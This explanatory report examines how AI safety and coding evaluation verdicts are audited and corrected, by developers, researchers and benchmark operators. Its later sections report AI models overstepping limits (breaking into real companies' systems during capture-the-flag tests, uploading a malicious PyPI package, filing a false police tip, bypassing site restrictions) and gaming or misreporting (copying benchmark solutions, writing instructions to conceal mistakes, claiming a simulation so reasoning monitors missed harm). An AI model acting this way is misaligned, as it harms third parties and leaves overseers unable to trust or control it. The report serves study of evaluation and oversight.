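The high share of false flags is partly due to the attacks. One of them, Best-of-N, tries a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the response that a grader rates most likely to be harmful. A grader that is rarely wrong about a safe response will still be wrong about a few in 10,000, and the attack selects those. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of any attack before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. A developer would have good reason to contest such results.

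The study's correction multiplies the reported failure rate by the share of flags that were right. In a test with one answer per prompt, this gives p(1 − m), where p is the reported rate and m is the share of flags that were wrong. A developer who overturned every false flag and left the passes alone would get the same rate. The study doesn't show how far this is below the true rate, because nobody read the answers that passed.

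The title refers to another test, in which four other graders judged 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful. On average they did only slightly better than chance. However, one grader had already misjudged every harmless response in this set, so the set was probably much harder than ordinary output. A more general finding is that when three of the graders misjudged a response, the fourth usually did too. So when a developer contests a flag by showing that other automated graders passed the response, that evidence is weaker than it seems.

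The table gives the share of wrong verdicts among flags and passes in the four studies.

| Audit | Wrong flags | Wrong passes |
|---|---|---|
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, responses with memory | 112 of 287 (39%) | 2 of 568 (0.4%) |
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 226 (19%) | 3 of 274 (1%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 10 of about 180 (6%) | 26 of about 90 (29%) |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 5,205 of 6,642 (78%) | Nobody checked |

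A developer that contests flags will often be right, but the share of false flags varies too much to assume a typical figure. It can also vary within a single test. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and that different graders often disagreed about the same input. The study had no reference answers, so it's unclear which grader was right in some of the disagreements.

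The wording of a grader's instructions also affects the balance between missed violations and false flags. In *UDHRBench*, the grader Fanar missed about 14 violations for every false flag under one set of instructions, about 20 under another, and about 5 when the instructions included worked examples. Whoever writes the instructions therefore has a large influence on how much there is to contest.

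### Reviewing only what a model failed

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding problems from real open-source projects. The model sees the code and a description of a bug, and writes a fix. It passes only if the fix passes all of a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by filtering 1,699 problems from an earlier one. Three experts reviewed each problem, so it started with fewer flawed problems than most benchmarks.

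By early 2026, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the problems. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any issue they raised.

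The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One problem could be solved without creating a function called "get_annotation", but the tests imported a function by that name, which made many valid fixes fail immediately. In 26 problems, the tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs. The other 7 problems had miscellaneous faults.

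The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The audit found flaws in 16.4% of the full benchmark and left 362 problems unreviewed. Auditing the problems o3 often failed was a sensible way to look for tests that are too strict, because such tests reject good fixes. Problems with tests that are too weak would mostly be among the 362, since those tests let bad fixes pass. Neither of the audit's two main categories covers weak tests.

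Acting on this audit alone could have changed scores substantially. A model that solved 404 of the 500 problems scores 80.8%. If its 96 failures included all 82 flawed problems, removing those 82 would raise its score to 96.7%. Any incorrect fixes that had passed would still count as successes.

OpenAI looked at surprising successes and found evidence that some passes were undeserved. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the reviewers thought almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 try to draw memorised solutions out of three models, including one each from Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. OpenAI stopped reporting scores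 on the benchmark instead of correcting them.

### Screening the whole set

OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Each flagged task got two further reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated the failures several times, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task from the description, tests and reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis.

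The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Many of the faults were of the same kinds as before. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task that asked for one space but whose hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

This audit also had a category for tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The agent review put 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) in this category, while the engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% (about 69 tasks). The engineers found about a quarter more broken tasks than the agents overall, but more than twice as many with weak tests. AI reviewers may therefore be particularly likely to overlook errors that help the model, though this is one comparison and the engineers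 tended to give tasks more labels.

The other 445 tasks got no second review, so nobody knows how many broken ones the filter missed. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task with weak tests produces fewer of these. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, and "not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286. This could mean that the filter was very accurate or that the engineers expected to find faults. Including some random unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped to separate these explanations and to estimate how many broken tasks the filter missed.

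OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history. Reviewing the task's wording and tests might not reveal such copying, so someone has to read what the model did on the runs that passed.

### Reviewing the passes

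Unlike OpenAI's first audit, METR (2026) concentrated on SWE-bench Verified fixes that had passed. Four maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into a project, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of the benchmark's projects without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing fixes, and the automated score was about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate.

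Not all of these were wrong verdicts. The maintainers could reject a fix for poor style as well as for failing to solve the problem, and the models, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work. METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had previously accepted, and they accepted only 68%. The 24-point gap is adjusted for this and would otherwise have been about 35 points. Some apparent errors in any audit are therefore the second reviewer's mistakes, and an audit that sends only disputed results to reviewers cannot measure them.

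METR's smaller check of failures reached a very different result from OpenAI's. Maintainers reviewed 31 fixes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found a valid fix for only one problem. One explanation is that OpenAI had selected problems that o3 often failed. Another is that OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a good fix, while METR asked whether a particular rejected fix was good. A model can submit a bad fix for a flawed problem, so a developer can't assume that every failure on a flawed problem is a false flag. METR's figure is also imprecise because it covers only 27 problems.

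For *VisualNeedle* (2026), a test of how well models find small details in crowded images, three people reviewed all 1,800 answers from six test runs. The automated grader had wrongly accepted 61 answers and wrongly rejected 3, so it gave the models a score of 47.3%, compared with 44.1% from the human reviewers. A team that had reviewed only the 949 rejected answers would have found just the 3 wrong rejections, raised the score to 47.4% and concluded that the grader was almost perfect.

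Reading every pass takes a lot of work, so researchers have developed ways to find the doubtful ones. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) uses a tool that writes new tests to expose differences between how a model's fix and the original human fix behave. The study applied it to fixes that SWE-bench Verified had counted as successes, and found some that looked plausible but were incorrect. *SWE-ABS* (2026) creates wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes stronger tests to catch them. Unlike a review of complaints, either method can lower a model's score.

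### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) describes a way to pick out suspicious questions without starting from any one model's failures. The method uses a table of results with a row for each model, a column for each question and a 1 wherever the model was right. If the questions all measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others. The method calculates how strongly each question's results agree with those of every other question and takes the average. Experts first review the questions with low or negative averages. For example, if weak models get a question right more often than strong ones, its answer key may be wrong.

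Experts reviewed the 50 questions that a detection method ranked most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the 50 had real flaws. Stanford HAI's own summary, *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), gives 84% as the precision across all nine, but the paper reports "up to" 84%. The figure also doesn't measure the share of bad questions in a benchmark, because experts reviewed only the questions the method ranked most suspicious.

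Some of the flaws had large effects. GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, marked "$7.00" wrong where the answer key gave 7, although the question itself wrote prices in that form. An earlier revision of the benchmark moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second. Truong and colleagues found 16 invalid questions that this revision had missed.

One of the nine was AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark with 5,693 prompts. A researcher who had helped write the benchmark reviewed the suspicious prompts. One uses heavy slang to ask for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to test whether the model will write a harmful stereotype. Models that wrote about actual birds scored better. A developer whose model misunderstood the slang had no reason to contest the result, but the method flagged the prompt anyway. The reviewer also found that the grading instructions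 were strict for some medical prompts and very loose for some business ones.

The method can't detect a safety prompt on which the grader wrongly passes every model, because results that don't vary between models can't be correlated with anything. Truong and colleagues also found that each of their statistical signals missed some invalid questions, and they recommend using results from 60 to 80 models by at least ten organisations. A developer testing its own model usually can't collect these, though a benchmark operator can. Stanford HAI reports a mixed reaction to the work from benchmark makers, most of whom accept the need for better measurement but are reluctant to commit to continuous maintenance.

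### Why coding results carry over only in part

An engineer who thinks that a test wrongly rejected a fix can run the code to see whether it works. A safety reviewer has only the response and a written standard, and MLCommons' reviewers often disagreed on how to score the same response. The number of false flags in a safety audit therefore depends partly on the definition of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful even if they would fail in practice. A reviewer concerned only with practical danger would have found even more false flags in the same responses.

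OpenAI's audits found faults mainly in the test items, and correcting an item once fixes it for every model. Most of the errors in the safety audits were misreadings of individual responses, like the 43 polite refusals in *SARSteer*, and someone has to correct these one response at a time. Safety tests also have bad items, as AIR-Bench shows, but nothing here suggests that they make up close to 30% of a typical safety benchmark.

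Passes also outnumber failures by more in safety tests than in these coding tests. The best models pass about 80% of the coding problems, or four for every failure, while a model that a grader flags 2% of the time has 49 passes for every flag. If 1 in 100 of those passes is wrong, the grader misses about one failure for every two it flags.

The coding researchers' controls should carry over to safety more easily than their percentages. Including responses already known to be safe, as METR did with good work, would show how often safety reviewers reject safe responses. Planting responses known to be unsafe, as *SWE-ABS* does with wrong fixes, would show how many a grader or reviewer misses, without a search through thousands of passes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a weaker control, requiring hired labellers to pass a quiz of ten pre-labelled examples before starting. The quiz checks whether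 labellers understand the standard, but not whether they still apply it several thousand responses later.

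## Re-examinations that developers have reported

Outside researchers can audit a public benchmark, but usually only the developer knows which of its results it re-examined before publishing them. Everyone else depends on what the developer writes in system cards, changelogs and incident reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described re-examinations that were unfavourable to them. Some lowered the developer's own scores, one improved a competitor's standing, and others uncovered harm that no test had caught. Few involve a developer overturning its own model's flagged safety failures, the practice that worries sceptics most.

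### Passes that Anthropic took back

Anthropic released the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on February 17, 2026, and revised it on March 6, listing the changes in a changelog at the front. The changes concern BrowseComp, a test of 1,266 questions that an AI agent has to answer by searching the web. Some answers have leaked online, so an agent can come across a leaked answer instead of working it out. Anthropic uses an automated pipeline to detect passes obtained this way, and an improved version found some that the original had missed.

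For Sonnet 4.6 working alone, the new pipeline found nine more undeserved passes. Anthropic marked all nine wrong, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. In a version of the test where several agents work together, the pipeline flagged 11 passes. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions. Sonnet still got five right, and the score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

On the same day, Anthropic made matching corrections to the card for Claude Opus 4.6. It marked three single-agent answers wrong and reran 11 multi-agent questions, eight of which were still correct. Each correction lowered the affected score by 0.24 percentage points.

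If Anthropic had marked the 11 multi-agent passes wrong, as it did with the single-agent ones, instead of rerunning them, Sonnet would have scored about 81.8% rather than 82.07%, and Opus about 85.9% rather than 86.57%. A rerun measures whether the model can find the answer without a leak, while re-marking records that it didn't do so the first time. Either method is defensible, but Anthropic corrected the single-agent and multi-agent scores differently, so a comparison between them mixes the two methods.

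Outsiders can check the arithmetic only because Anthropic published the raw score, the count and the adjusted score together. Nine answers out of 1,266 is 0.71 points, which matches the single-agent correction. There is a trivial discrepancy in Sonnet's multi-agent test, where six answers failed the rerun. That should have lowered the score by 0.47 points, but the reported drop of 0.55 points corresponds to seven answers.

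The corrections were also partial, because Anthropic re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent setting. The scores for the other settings in each card still include any undeserved passes, so the best setting now looks slightly closer to them than it should. Neither changelog mentions a search for correct answers that the grader rejected. This re-examination was one-sided too, but it lowered the developer's score.

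A drop of less than a point on a web-search test does a developer little harm, however. BrowseComp is not among the dangerous-capability tests that Anthropic uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Every numerical correction in the two changelogs lowers a capability score, by between 0.1 and 0.71 points, and none changes the result of a safety test. The safety results may have been right the first time, or nobody may have rechecked them after publication. The changelogs also leave out whatever Anthropic re-examined before the cards appeared.

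Anthropic has a separate rule for dangerous capabilities. During training it tests several snapshots (saved versions) of a model, including some without safety training, and its assessment uses the highest score that any of them achieved. Picking the best of several noisy scores overstates ability. If five snapshots would each solve half of 100 tasks on average, the best of the five would typically solve about 56. When the purpose is to show that a model is not dangerous, that overstatement provides a safety margin. A developer that reruns failures until they pass is also choosing among noisy results, but it keeps the most reassuring one.

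### Claims that Anthropic narrowed

Some corrections change a claim instead of a number. Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview three days after publication to make clear that the company's red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. Readers of the original could have thought the system had been tested more thoroughly than it was.

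The Opus 4.6 changelog has a subtler example. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for certain future models. The first version of the card said the promise covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5. About five days later, Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", which is narrower but matches the wording of the original promise.

Anthropic made a larger correction in its second Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February 2026, when it published its first report, from "very low" to "low". The first report had not considered the platforms on which contractors chat with the models to provide feedback. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that this gap had increased real-world risk, but acknowledged that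 finding one such gap made it more likely that others existed.

The original rating was too favourable because nobody had looked at the contractor platforms. No outputs there had been flagged, so rereading flagged outputs would not have found the error.

### Runs that no grader had flagged

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the results.

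The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations.

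In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and it accessed several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had not noticed any of them, and neither had the two affected organisations it had reached by the time of the report.

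These runs had escaped notice partly because a capture-the-flag exercise measures skill. It is naturally scored on whether the model obtained the flag, and a model can pass or fail on that score while breaking into someone else's computers. Reviewing flagged failures can show whether a grader applied its rule correctly but not that the rule left something out, because the grader never flagged the runs that would reveal the omission.

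Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of them. Two-sided samples work well for estimating a grader's error rates, but they are therefore a poor way to find rare and serious events. Those call for a search for particular warning signs, such as Anthropic's search for evidence that the model had reached the internet.

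In September, Anthropic reported that the targeted July search, which had relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, which was preparing its own investigation. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from non-cybersecurity tests and from training. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

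Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check on the search, much like planting known failures in a sample, but four is a small number. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. An AI reviewer can also be misled. In an Anthropic test, monitors that read models' written reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led them to judge that nothing real was at stake.

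### A favourable result that did not survive a rerun

The September report also withdrew part of the July one. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, since the models had been wrongly told that they were offline. It had been somewhat reassured by its newest model, an internal research version, which broke into one company's application, worked out that the target was real, and stopped by itself.

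Anthropic then reran parts of the transcripts, restarting the models from chosen points and sometimes changing the evidence they saw. The research model did not stop in most of the reruns, and Anthropic concluded that the original outcome may have been lucky. The July account had counted that single good result in the model's favour, and rerunning only failures would not have shown that it was unusual.

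The reruns also changed Anthropic's interpretation of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had written many times that its surroundings were simulated, and in July Anthropic largely took this at face value. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as a form of misalignment, made up of biased reasoning and recklessness, and regrets making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

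In this case, Anthropic re-examined its own published verdict and made it harsher, which is good evidence that re-examination can work against a company's interests. The causes were unusual, though. A competitor's disclosure prompted the original search, and the runs that Anthropic had missed turned up because METR was going to see the transcripts. METR's investigation covers all four incidents, under an agreement that initially runs for eight weeks.

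### Ordinary runs with unwanted side effects

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes more cases from the same transcript review, involving four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the cybersecurity incidents.

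In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Haiku filled in the page's tip form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. The page contained no description of a suspect. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that Haiku's instructions barred steps such as logging in or sharing personal information but did not prohibit submitting forms. A grader that checked the run against those instructions could reasonably have passed it.

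Haiku sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. The police department's system had marked it as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the department still publicly called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Unlike a flagged failure, which reaches a reviewer soon after the test, an unflagged one goes unreviewed until somebody has a reason to look.

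According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, Anthropic has since dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and built tools to detect and block these behaviours automatically. The tools will flag some failures that would otherwise have been missed. They will also make it harder to compare Anthropic's incident counts before and after their introduction, since a higher count could come from better detection.

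In September 2026 OpenAI published six incident reports, which the Romanian news agency Mediafax summarised in *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In one incident, models writing summaries for their own later use included instructions to conceal mistakes or other misbehaviour. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% of those it monitored while training GPT-6 Astra.

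Both figures are rates of detection, so the eightfold fall may not match the real improvement. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.2% of innocent summaries, most of Astra's detections would be false and the real improvement would be much larger. If Astra had become better at wording such instructions innocently, the real improvement would be smaller. OpenAI warned that its incident reports are individual cases and don't measure how often the behaviour occurs.

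### Reviewing a competitor's failures

In 2025, OpenAI reviewed flagged safety failures in Anthropic's models. That June and July, each company ran some of its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings on August 27. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with StrongREJECT v2, a jailbreak test that puts each of 60 forbidden questions into roughly 20 disguised forms. An automated grader scored how bad each answer was. The published figure covers only the worst tenth of the answers, so that many easy refusals can't hide a weakness.

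That choice makes the figure very sensitive to false flags. If the grader wrongly gave the maximum badness score to 5% of a perfectly safe model's 1,200 answers, those 60 answers would make up about half of the worst tenth, and the model would score about 0.5 instead of 1.

The Claude models scored slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read "a large selection of errors" by hand and concluded that grader mistakes accounted for most of the gap. The grader misjudged every model, but it misjudged Claude more often, usually when a model declined a request gently or redirected it to something harmless.

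In one prompt, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants without breaking anti-discrimination law. Sonnet 4 refused to advise on discrimination, and the grader passed it. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit and rental history, and told the landlord to apply them to everyone. The grader counted that as a failure. The *SARSteer* annotators found much the same mistake in the grading of polite refusals.

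OpenAI had nothing to gain from clearing a competitor's models, so its conclusion is more credible than if Anthropic had reached it. But OpenAI didn't report how many errors it read or overturned, or give a corrected score. Its account describes a review of apparent failures but not of passes. Readers know the direction of the correction and roughly how large OpenAI thought it was, but they can't recalculate the results themselves.

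OpenAI also explained why some of the comparisons were unfair to its own models. One test measured whether models keep following a developer's instructions when users pressure them not to. It consisted of conversations that human testers had found while attacking particular models, and the set was built to probe OpenAI's own. A test assembled from one model's past failures tends to make other models look better, and Claude did well on this one, as OpenAI expected.

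Some of the failures on that test resulted from flawed instructions. One instruction told the model to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a friend's apparent allergic reaction. Every model abandoned verse and gave direct medical help, which the test counts as a failure but OpenAI called an alignment success. Correcting that item would raise every model's score equally, whereas the grader's mistakes about gentle refusals lowered Claude's score the most.

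*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, in which Claude Opus 4 scored roughly 1,250 long simulated conversations per measure. Claude was judging its own company's models alongside OpenAI's, but it did not see which model it was judging, except in rare cases where a model named itself. The researchers concluded that o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, and cautioned that automated scoring of such conversations is not completely reliable.

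The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Each could then contest the other's findings in private, but neither could settle a dispute alone because its competitor held the original results.

The table lists the re-examinations of test scores. Most come from one developer and the rest from another, so the table doesn't show how common such corrections are across the industry.

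| Re-examination | Verdicts reopened | Verdicts changed | Reviewer | Opposite error checked? | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 9 passes | 9 | Automated pipeline | Not reported | 74.72%, 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 11 passes, rerun | 6 | Automated pipeline, then a rerun | Not reported | 82.62%, 82.07% |
| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, one agent | 3 passes | 3 | Automated pipeline | Not reported | 83.97%, 83.73% |
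| Opus 4.6, BrowseComp, several agents | 11 passes, rerun | 3 | Automated pipeline, then a rerun | Not reported | 86.81%, 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) with tools | 3 cases of cheating | Not stated | Automated pipeline | Not reported | 53.1%, 53.0% |
| Claude models on OpenAI's jailbreak test | "A large selection" of failures | Not stated | OpenAI researchers | Not reported | Before only |

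The only row about flagged safety failures is also the only one without an adjusted score. This may be partly because an automated pipeline produces a count as it runs, while researchers reading answers to understand a result may never keep a tally. But without a count of the flags it overturned, a developer can't publish an adjusted rate that others can check.

### One patch and who checked it

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave an early version to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo found the model so willing to scheme and deceive that it advised against releasing that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its first to include a detailed alignment assessment.

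Anthropic did not contest the finding. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests of the early version, which it linked to a broader tendency to go along with harmful instructions. After further training, Anthropic judged that it had at least substantially reduced the problem. The card gives Apollo's assessment of the early version, but the evidence about later versions comes from Anthropic's own testing, not a second round by Apollo.

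Anthropic may well have been right about the fix. It had reason to look hard, since it was about to release the model under its own name, and it did not have to publish such blunt advice about an unreleased version. But Anthropic retested its own patch, and the outside organisation that found the problem did not confirm that it was gone. For the released model, readers had only Anthropic's assessment, because the outside one covered a version they could not use.

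A retest by Apollo would also have needed new scenarios beyond the ones that had triggered the early version's behavior. The Opus 4.6 card, published nine months later, has a section on Apollo's testing, but results for a later model can't show whether the 2025 patch worked.

### Results from before and after mitigation

The Opus 4 card at least shows that there was a problem before the patch. A card that gives only the final result can hide how much depends on the fix. Suppose two products each give an unsafe answer to 1% of harmful prompts. Without safeguards, one would fail on 2% of those prompts and the other on 40%, but a filter catches almost all of the second product's unsafe answers. The two products look equally safe in the published record, but the second becomes far more dangerous if somebody gets around the filter.

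Publishing results from before and after mitigation (a patch to the model or an added safeguard) would separate the two. It would also make patches easier to judge, if the results included a held-out test.

Developers already collect much of this information. Anthropic runs its cybersecurity capability tests without the safeguards on its released models, to measure what the underlying model can do. Its September report gives several results for the safeguards. Its newer live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. The filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic had analysed in depth, and the automatic checks in Claude Code would have blocked two. The monitors that read reasoning would have missed the PyPI case. These results show which layer of protection fails and when, which a single rate for the finished product would have hidden.

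The same report compares models before and after changes in training. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems. Anthropic also built a new held-out test of biased reasoning, on which the two newer models had the lowest rates of any model it tested. This result is better evidence of a general improvement because it doesn't depend on re-creating one known incident.

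OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that when the company identifies a way in which a model fails, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around that failure and tracks results from one model to the next. This is a sensible way to notice if an old problem comes back. But engineers have had time to work on those tasks before each new model arrives, so a falling failure rate does not necessarily mean that the models are safer. Partly to compensate for this, OpenAI also tries to estimate how models behave in real use and uses AI agents to search for new kinds of misbehaviour.

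There are reasonable objections to publishing both figures. The earlier figure describes a system that no customer uses, and a newspaper may report the alarming number and leave out the reassuring one. A developer that published both would also look worse than a competitor that published only its final results. And a model may go through a dozen versions between the first test and release, most of which people outside the company have no reason to care about.

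These objections are stronger against publishing every intermediate result than against publishing two. The rate just before the safeguards were added and the rate in the released product, measured on the same prompts, would be enough to show what the safeguards contribute. Comparison between companies is a real problem, but it arises because competitors don't publish their figures. If every developer published both rates, none would be penalised for it.

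### What developers leave undescribed

All of this evidence comes from re-examinations that a developer chose to describe, or that became public because an outsider was involved. If a developer overturned 300 flagged failures before publication and printed only the adjusted rate, readers of its system card would have no way to tell. Teams may also leave out ordinary corrections of false flags simply because they regard them as routine quality control. The published cases probably over-represent incidents that were embarrassing enough to need an explanation and corrections that reflect well on the company's candour.

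Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Google DeepMind combines automated safety tests with manual attacks by specialist teams, and that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews. General descriptions like these don't show how often the experts disagreed with the automated verdicts, or whether they read any cases that passed.

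The number of undescribed cases may be large. In September 2026, Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) summarised an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Axios' sources said many were not yet public. The total includes both successful and unsuccessful attempts to get around safeguards, and some incidents came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused real-world damage. The few dozen cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail are a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

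Members of the US Congress have asked Anthropic about the period before the disclosures began. In a follow-up letter, they asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. According to the letter, which Rep. Casar's office published, Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter, dated August 10, had not addressed that question.

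## Disputes with outside testers, benchmark operators and regulators

When an outsider gives the first verdict on a model, the developer can overturn it only by persuading the outsider that it was wrong. In some settings, the developer can also refuse publication or choose which version of the model the outsider scores, without having to persuade anyone. These options can change the published record more than a successful argument about one flag, because they remove whole results.

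### MLCommons: practice first, little to argue about later

A few months after AILuminate's first release, MLCommons announced a benchmarking policy setting out which systems it would test from then on. For the first release, it had worked with developers to pick one leading model and one cheaper or more accessible model from each, and had offered its sponsors the option of appearing in the public results.

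For the later jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues ranked downloadable models by their Hugging Face downloads over the previous month and selected at most one per developer in each of two size classes. A developer therefore could not put forward its safest model. The benchmark lost two of the ten selected models, but only because the service hosting them changed its offerings.

The online practice test, a developer's best chance to find grading errors, uses the same private grader as the official test and a random sample of about half the full prompt set. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require companies that advertise an official grade to name the language, the benchmark version and the system tested, and prohibit anyone from publishing practice results. This ban stops developers from running the practice test many times and advertising the best result. It also keeps readers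 from learning how much a model's score improved between practice and the official test, or whether the developer made the model safer or only tuned it to the grader.

If the official grade differs significantly from the practice grade, the developer can write to MLCommons, which says it will help work out why. MLCommons decides the outcome, but developers probably write only when the official grade is worse, because they can keep quiet about a better one.

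Some developers can also keep a result out of the record. The French results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* list xAI's Grok-3 preview, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super under "Opt Out". All three met the requirements for inclusion, but their developers either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. MLCommons doesn't say which reason applies to which model. Readers can see from the list that these models' grades are missing, but not what the grades would have been.

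The jailbreak benchmark accepted only a ban on benchmarking as a reason to leave out a model, but it left out closed models, partly because their terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. Companies with closed models write those terms, so they have the most power to keep their models out of the benchmark.

Publishing a grade for each configuration makes the record more useful because readers can see what a filter adds. In the first English results, MLCommons graded Mistral Large "Fair" on its own and "Good" with output moderation, a filter that checks the model's answers. Ministral 8B, a smaller model from the same company, showed the same difference.

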